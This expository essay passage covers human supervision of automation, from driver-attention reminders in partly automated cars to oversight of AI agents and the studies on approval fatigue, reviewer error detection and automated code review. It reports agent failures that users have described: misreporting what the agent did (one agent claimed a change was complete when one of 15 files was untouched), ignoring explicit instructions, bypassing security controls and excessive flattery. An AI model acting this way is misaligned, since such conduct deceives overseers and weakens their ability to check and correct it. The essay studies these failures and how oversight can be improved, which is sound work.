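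Manual periods also add work, and the operator is more likely to make ordinary errors while doing by hand what the automation does well. A designer would therefore want to schedule manual periods when other demands are low, not during a busy approach.

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) identifies six approaches from a survey of influential research in several industries. One is to reduce the time people spend supervising. The paper concerns partly automated cars, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road and taking over.

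| Approach | Studies recommending it |
|---|---|
| Avoid asking people to supervise automation | Less than about 5% |
| Reduce the time or the range of conditions in which automation is active | About 50% |
| Change how people experience the role, for example by sharing control | Less than about 20% |
| Use training, selection or rewards | About 50% |
| Support people's thinking and mental models | About 70% or more |
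| Make use of the task and the surroundings | About 70% or more |

These figures measure what researchers recommend, not what works, and a study could recommend several approaches. The survey looked for research on keeping people engaged in supervision, so it probably included few researchers who wanted to eliminate human supervision.

The case for avoiding supervision is stronger than its place in the table suggests. Cabrall and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that designers often automate a task because people make errors, then leave people to watch for the automation's errors, a job they also do poorly. Cabrall and colleagues also describe Banks and colleagues' (2018) on-road study of drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, which found signs of complacency and excessive trust. Banks and colleagues argued that either the driver should keep control of steering or speed, or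 the car should do everything without needing the driver.

A car that needs no supervision must handle its own failures, which makes it much harder to build than a partially automated one. Until designers can build such a car, removing partial automation also removes whatever safety it provides when drivers pay attention. Judging whether removal is worthwhile requires accident rates from real roads, which laboratory studies of attention cannot provide.

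### Reminding drivers to watch the road

Car makers have mostly left drivers to supervise the automation and added reminders to pay attention. Cabrall and colleagues examined manuals, websites and press releases for seven partly automated systems on sale around 2017. Most systems tracked the driver's attention indirectly, from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane. Only General Motors used a camera facing the driver, and Infiniti's system appeared to have no reminder.

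Tesla's reminders had the most stages. In owners' videos, the car first displayed a message asking the driver to hold the wheel. The edge of the instrument display began to flash at 2 seconds, and the car beeped at 15 and 25 seconds. At about 30 seconds, the car disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive and began to slow down, and at 37 seconds it switched on the hazard lights. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 900 metres in 30 seconds. A steering sensor could also fail to detect a hand resting lightly on the wheel, and a driver reading a phone could avoid the reminders by gripping the wheel firmly.

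Cameras come closer to measuring attention. European Union law requires all new cars from July 2026 to have a system that warns distracted drivers. The technical rules, adopted in 2023, define distraction by where drivers look and for how long. At 50 kilometres an hour or more, for example, the system must warn a driver who has been looking down for about three and a half seconds.

Such a rule should detect a driver reading a phone, and much sooner than the 2017 reminders would have. It cannot detect one who is looking ahead but thinking about something else, because that driver's gaze meets the requirement. Watching the road also does not guarantee a response. In the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but some drivers still hit an object they were looking at.

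Reminders are therefore best suited to drivers who have looked away. If a driver is watching the road but expecting the car to act, a display that shows whether the car has detected the object ahead could correct that expectation, if the driver has time to read it. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments would have had little time to look at a display and then brake, because the object came into view so late.

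## Supervising AI agents

A person supervising an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, mostly sees text that the agent has produced, whereas a driver in a partly automated car can see the road directly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the screen of Magentic-UI, a research system for agents that use a web browser. The user first gets an editable plan. As the agent works, the screen fills with descriptions of its actions, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. The agent asks for approval before an irreversible action and finishes with an answer and a summary. Users can run several tasks at once, and eight of the 12 people who tried the system wanted to do something else while it worked.

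People are also handing over more of their work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent that August. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Their organisation, METR, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, so someone who knows the project might need less time. Half of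 a model's attempts fail on tasks as long as its time horizon, and the supervisor has to identify which ones.

### Approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current agents erodes the attention needed to supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe and correct. The agent keeps interrupting them for permission, and they stop paying close attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). Logs arrive faster than anyone can read them. Over months, people who no longer do the task themselves lose the skill they need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on approvals from tired users, which would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

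This position paper argues from existing research and reports no new experiment. Much of that research concerns older automation, including Bainbridge's 1983 analysis, work on complacency and loss of situation awareness, and a study of repeated alerts in clinical software. Some of the newer evidence comes from studies of people writing essays or chatting with a language model. The most relevant findings concern experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues raise the training loop as a possibility but have not observed it.

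Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build agents, also identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to approve individual actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the problem grows with the number of agents, and that scrutiny can fail long before any visible accident.

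A supervisor who approves requests faster over time may be tired, or may have learned that the agent is usually right. As with complacency, what matters is whether they check less than the agent's reliability warrants. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them, which would help to determine this.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
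| Strategic friction | Users record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | Users review related actions together and approve only those that need human judgment |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors or tracks how review times change |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
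| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise and do not benefit from approving the work |

Experiments on older automation give some support to two of these proposals. A short period of manual control improved later monitoring in a flight simulation, and students in Berlin checked a diagnostic aid more often after seeing it miss faults. Neither experiment involved judging long pieces of text or code. The proposals also have drawbacks, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. People may dislike systems that slow them down, and tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could use for other purposes.

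### How often reviewers catch errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that visibly failed the supplied checks, and one with a silent defect, an error the checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

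They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
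| Checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Investigated a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed it another way | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never investigated a specific risk in the task's requirements. This fits Billman and colleagues' account of how pilots monitor, in which a useful look begins with a question. Programming skill seemed to help people find the right question. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

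Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Smart glasses recorded where participants looked. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people made fewer fixations (pauses of the eyes) a minute when they corrected the defect (147) than when they did not (167). But the 16 people who corrected one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task they got right. The first comparison probably reflects differences between people more than differences in how carefully they checked. Both comparisons are based on how often the eyes paused, not on which lines of code they paused on,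 so they cannot show whether someone read the faulty line and overlooked the error.

Performance improved from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Participants saw their first-round results between rounds, and one said the results made him suspect "a trap in the questions". They were no more likely to go beyond the required check, but they recognised the defect more often when they checked. The improvement resembles the Berlin finding that people become more careful after a failure, though practice could also explain it. It also counts against a simple version of Mitchell and colleagues' argument, because people did not get worse at supervising the agent within a session. The study was too short to test whether skills decline over months.

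Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Fading caution alone cannot explain a rate as low as 9 percent, because it should only have returned the six to roughly the level before the visible failure in the same round, when people fixed about 39 percent of silent defects.

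These detection rates may not carry over to ordinary work. A third of the agent's solutions had silent defects and another third failed visibly, so participants had more reason to expect errors than someone using a more reliable agent. But nothing important depended on the code, and at least one participant said he would have checked high-stakes work more carefully.

People also miss many errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a scientific paper, and 68 percent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. People may therefore miss errors in an agent's report for the same reasons they miss them in a colleague's.

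### Logs and summaries

Some critics think better displays would solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI's ordinary display, which many found long and repetitive. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

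The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. But an agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a price, and a flowchart wouldn't show that kind of mistake.

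The final design therefore listed the requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, a clearer display can make a wrong answer more convincing, so designers should test both whether users catch errors and how quickly they finish.

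### Failures that users report

Laboratory tasks contain only the errors that researchers think to study, so Mittal and colleagues looked at what goes wrong in everyday use. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to identify reports of agents behaving in ways their users did not expect. The model found 6,623 such failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. The most common were continuing without making progress (15 percent), ignoring an explicit instruction (13 percent), departing from the expected course of work (12 percent) and misreporting what the agent had done (10 percent). In one case, an agent reported that a change was complete when it had not updated one of the 15 files involved.

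These percentages describe complaints, not how often agents fail. People can report only the failures they eventually notice, and they are more likely to post about frustrating ones. The language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios from five categories. Users tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability across the categories. They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious and least noticeable failures. The survey measured only expectations, since nobody had to detect a failure, and users may have rated some failures as more serious because they seemed easy to miss.

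The survey also suggests that supervisors may underestimate how often agents fail. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 respondents could describe a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, yet none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted. Users who decide how much to check from memory of past problems may therefore check too little.

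### Watching two robots

People who supervise robots can usually see them move, so their work is closer to watching dials. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, recorded the eye movements of 12 novices who watched recordings of two robots at work for eight minutes, with three camera views of each robot on the screen. They gave each activity an attraction score, which is the share of switches to a robot that came during that activity, divided by the share of time the robot spent on it. If a robot spent 10 percent of the session grasping objects and 20 percent of the switches to it came during grasping, grasping would score 2.

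Precise gripper movements and actions with a clear goal scored above 1, while driving around and standing still scored below 1. Movement alone does not easily explain this, because a robot driving across a room moves more than one closing its gripper. People may have looked when they expected something important to happen, as SEEV predicts. The low score for standing still could be a problem, because a motionless robot may be stuck and need help. One participant described getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover an object.

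Participants later watched replays and labelled some of their gaze shifts as deliberate or reactive. One said he "just wanted to check how Robot 2 was doing", while another had noticed a large bottle-like object. These labels cannot establish whether a shift was top-down or bottom-up. One participant could not tell whether the replay had helped her remember her reasons or made her invent them. The researchers had also asked everyone to talk to the robots while watching, which may have changed where they looked. Each person saw a different pair of recordings. The study therefore provides little evidence about stable differences between individual operators, or about professionals who must step in when a robot fails.

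### What carries over from dials and cockpits

Expectancy and value probably also influence how people supervise AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less after repeated successes. One said that once the system was doing a good job, "then I become mindless". Effort matters as well, since several Magentic-UI users found it tedious to reconstruct what had happened while they were away.

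Peripheral motion is much less useful for monitoring text than for monitoring dials. In Eisma and colleagues' experiments, a moving pointer attracted people's eyes, and its movement indicated something about the reading. New lines in an agent's log also move, but a false statement scrolls past in the same way as a true one, and an agent repeating a failed step can produce as much movement as one making progress. An error in fluent text can also look normal. A wrong price has the same font, size and colour as the right one, so only someone who knows or checks the price will notice the error.

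An approval request is easier to notice than a mode change in a cockpit, because the agent stops and waits for an answer. The difficulty is understanding what the action will do. The Boeing 747-400 pilots had a similar problem when they looked at "VNAV ALT" and did not realise that it would prevent their descent. Making the request larger or brighter would not help with this.

Supervisors of agents have one advantage over pilots because much of the agents' work can wait for review. A developer can leave code unused until someone has reviewed it, whereas an aircraft keeps descending while its crew reads a checklist. Supervisors lose this advantage when an agent makes a payment or deletes the only copy of a file.

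### Reviewing only the exceptions

If reviewers have limited attention, it may be safer to send them fewer actions to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. A reviewer with an hour could spend 12 minutes on each of the five, but only about seven seconds on each of the 500. The paper argues that the second system can be less safe because routine requests leave less attention for a dangerous one. Its results come from modelling, not from a study of human reviewers.

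*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. Part of its evidence is that the success rate on a benchmark of real software problems rose from about 2 percent in early tests to more than 70 percent by late 2025. But solving a problem is a different skill from recognising that someone else's solution is incomplete. If people review only exceptional cases, someone or something has to select those cases, and automated reviewers vary greatly in how well they do this.

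In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent judged 300 small programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty ones but rejected 18 percent of the correct ones. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied the harder problem of judging changes to existing software without the project's official tests. The automated checks caught 76 percent of the faulty changes made by the model GPT-5.4 but also rejected 66 percent of the correct ones. Work may be hardest to judge when its correctness depends on knowledge of a particular project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), AI reviewers checked instruction files for coding agents and identified less than 4 percent of the flaws that people had flagged. One AI reviewer praised a file's description of the folder structure, which a person had marked as wrong.

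The table applies the results for small programs and for software changes to 1,000 pieces of work, of which 200 are faulty. The number of faulty pieces is invented, and the calculation assumes that the automated reviewer reaches a verdict on every piece.

| | Rates for small programs | Rates for software changes |
|---|---|---|
| Work sent to a person | 346 | 680 |
| Share of that work that is faulty | 58% | 22% |
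| Faulty work that no person sees | 0 | 48 |

At the first set of rates, the person reads about a third as much and has good reason to expect a fault in each piece. At the second set, they still read two thirds of the work, and faults are hardly more common in it than before. They would then find more faults than by reading everything only if reading less made them much more careful. For example, someone who would catch 39 percent of the faults when reading everything would need to catch more than about 51 percent (0.39/0.76) of the faults in the work they receive, because that work contains only 76 percent of all the faults.

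Adding automated reviewers may not help much if they make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that provided only about as much independent evidence as two. An organisation can estimate what its automated reviewer misses by having people inspect a random sample of the work the reviewer accepts. At the rates for software changes, a sample of 20 would contain three faulty pieces on average, and a person who catches 39 percent of faults would find about one.
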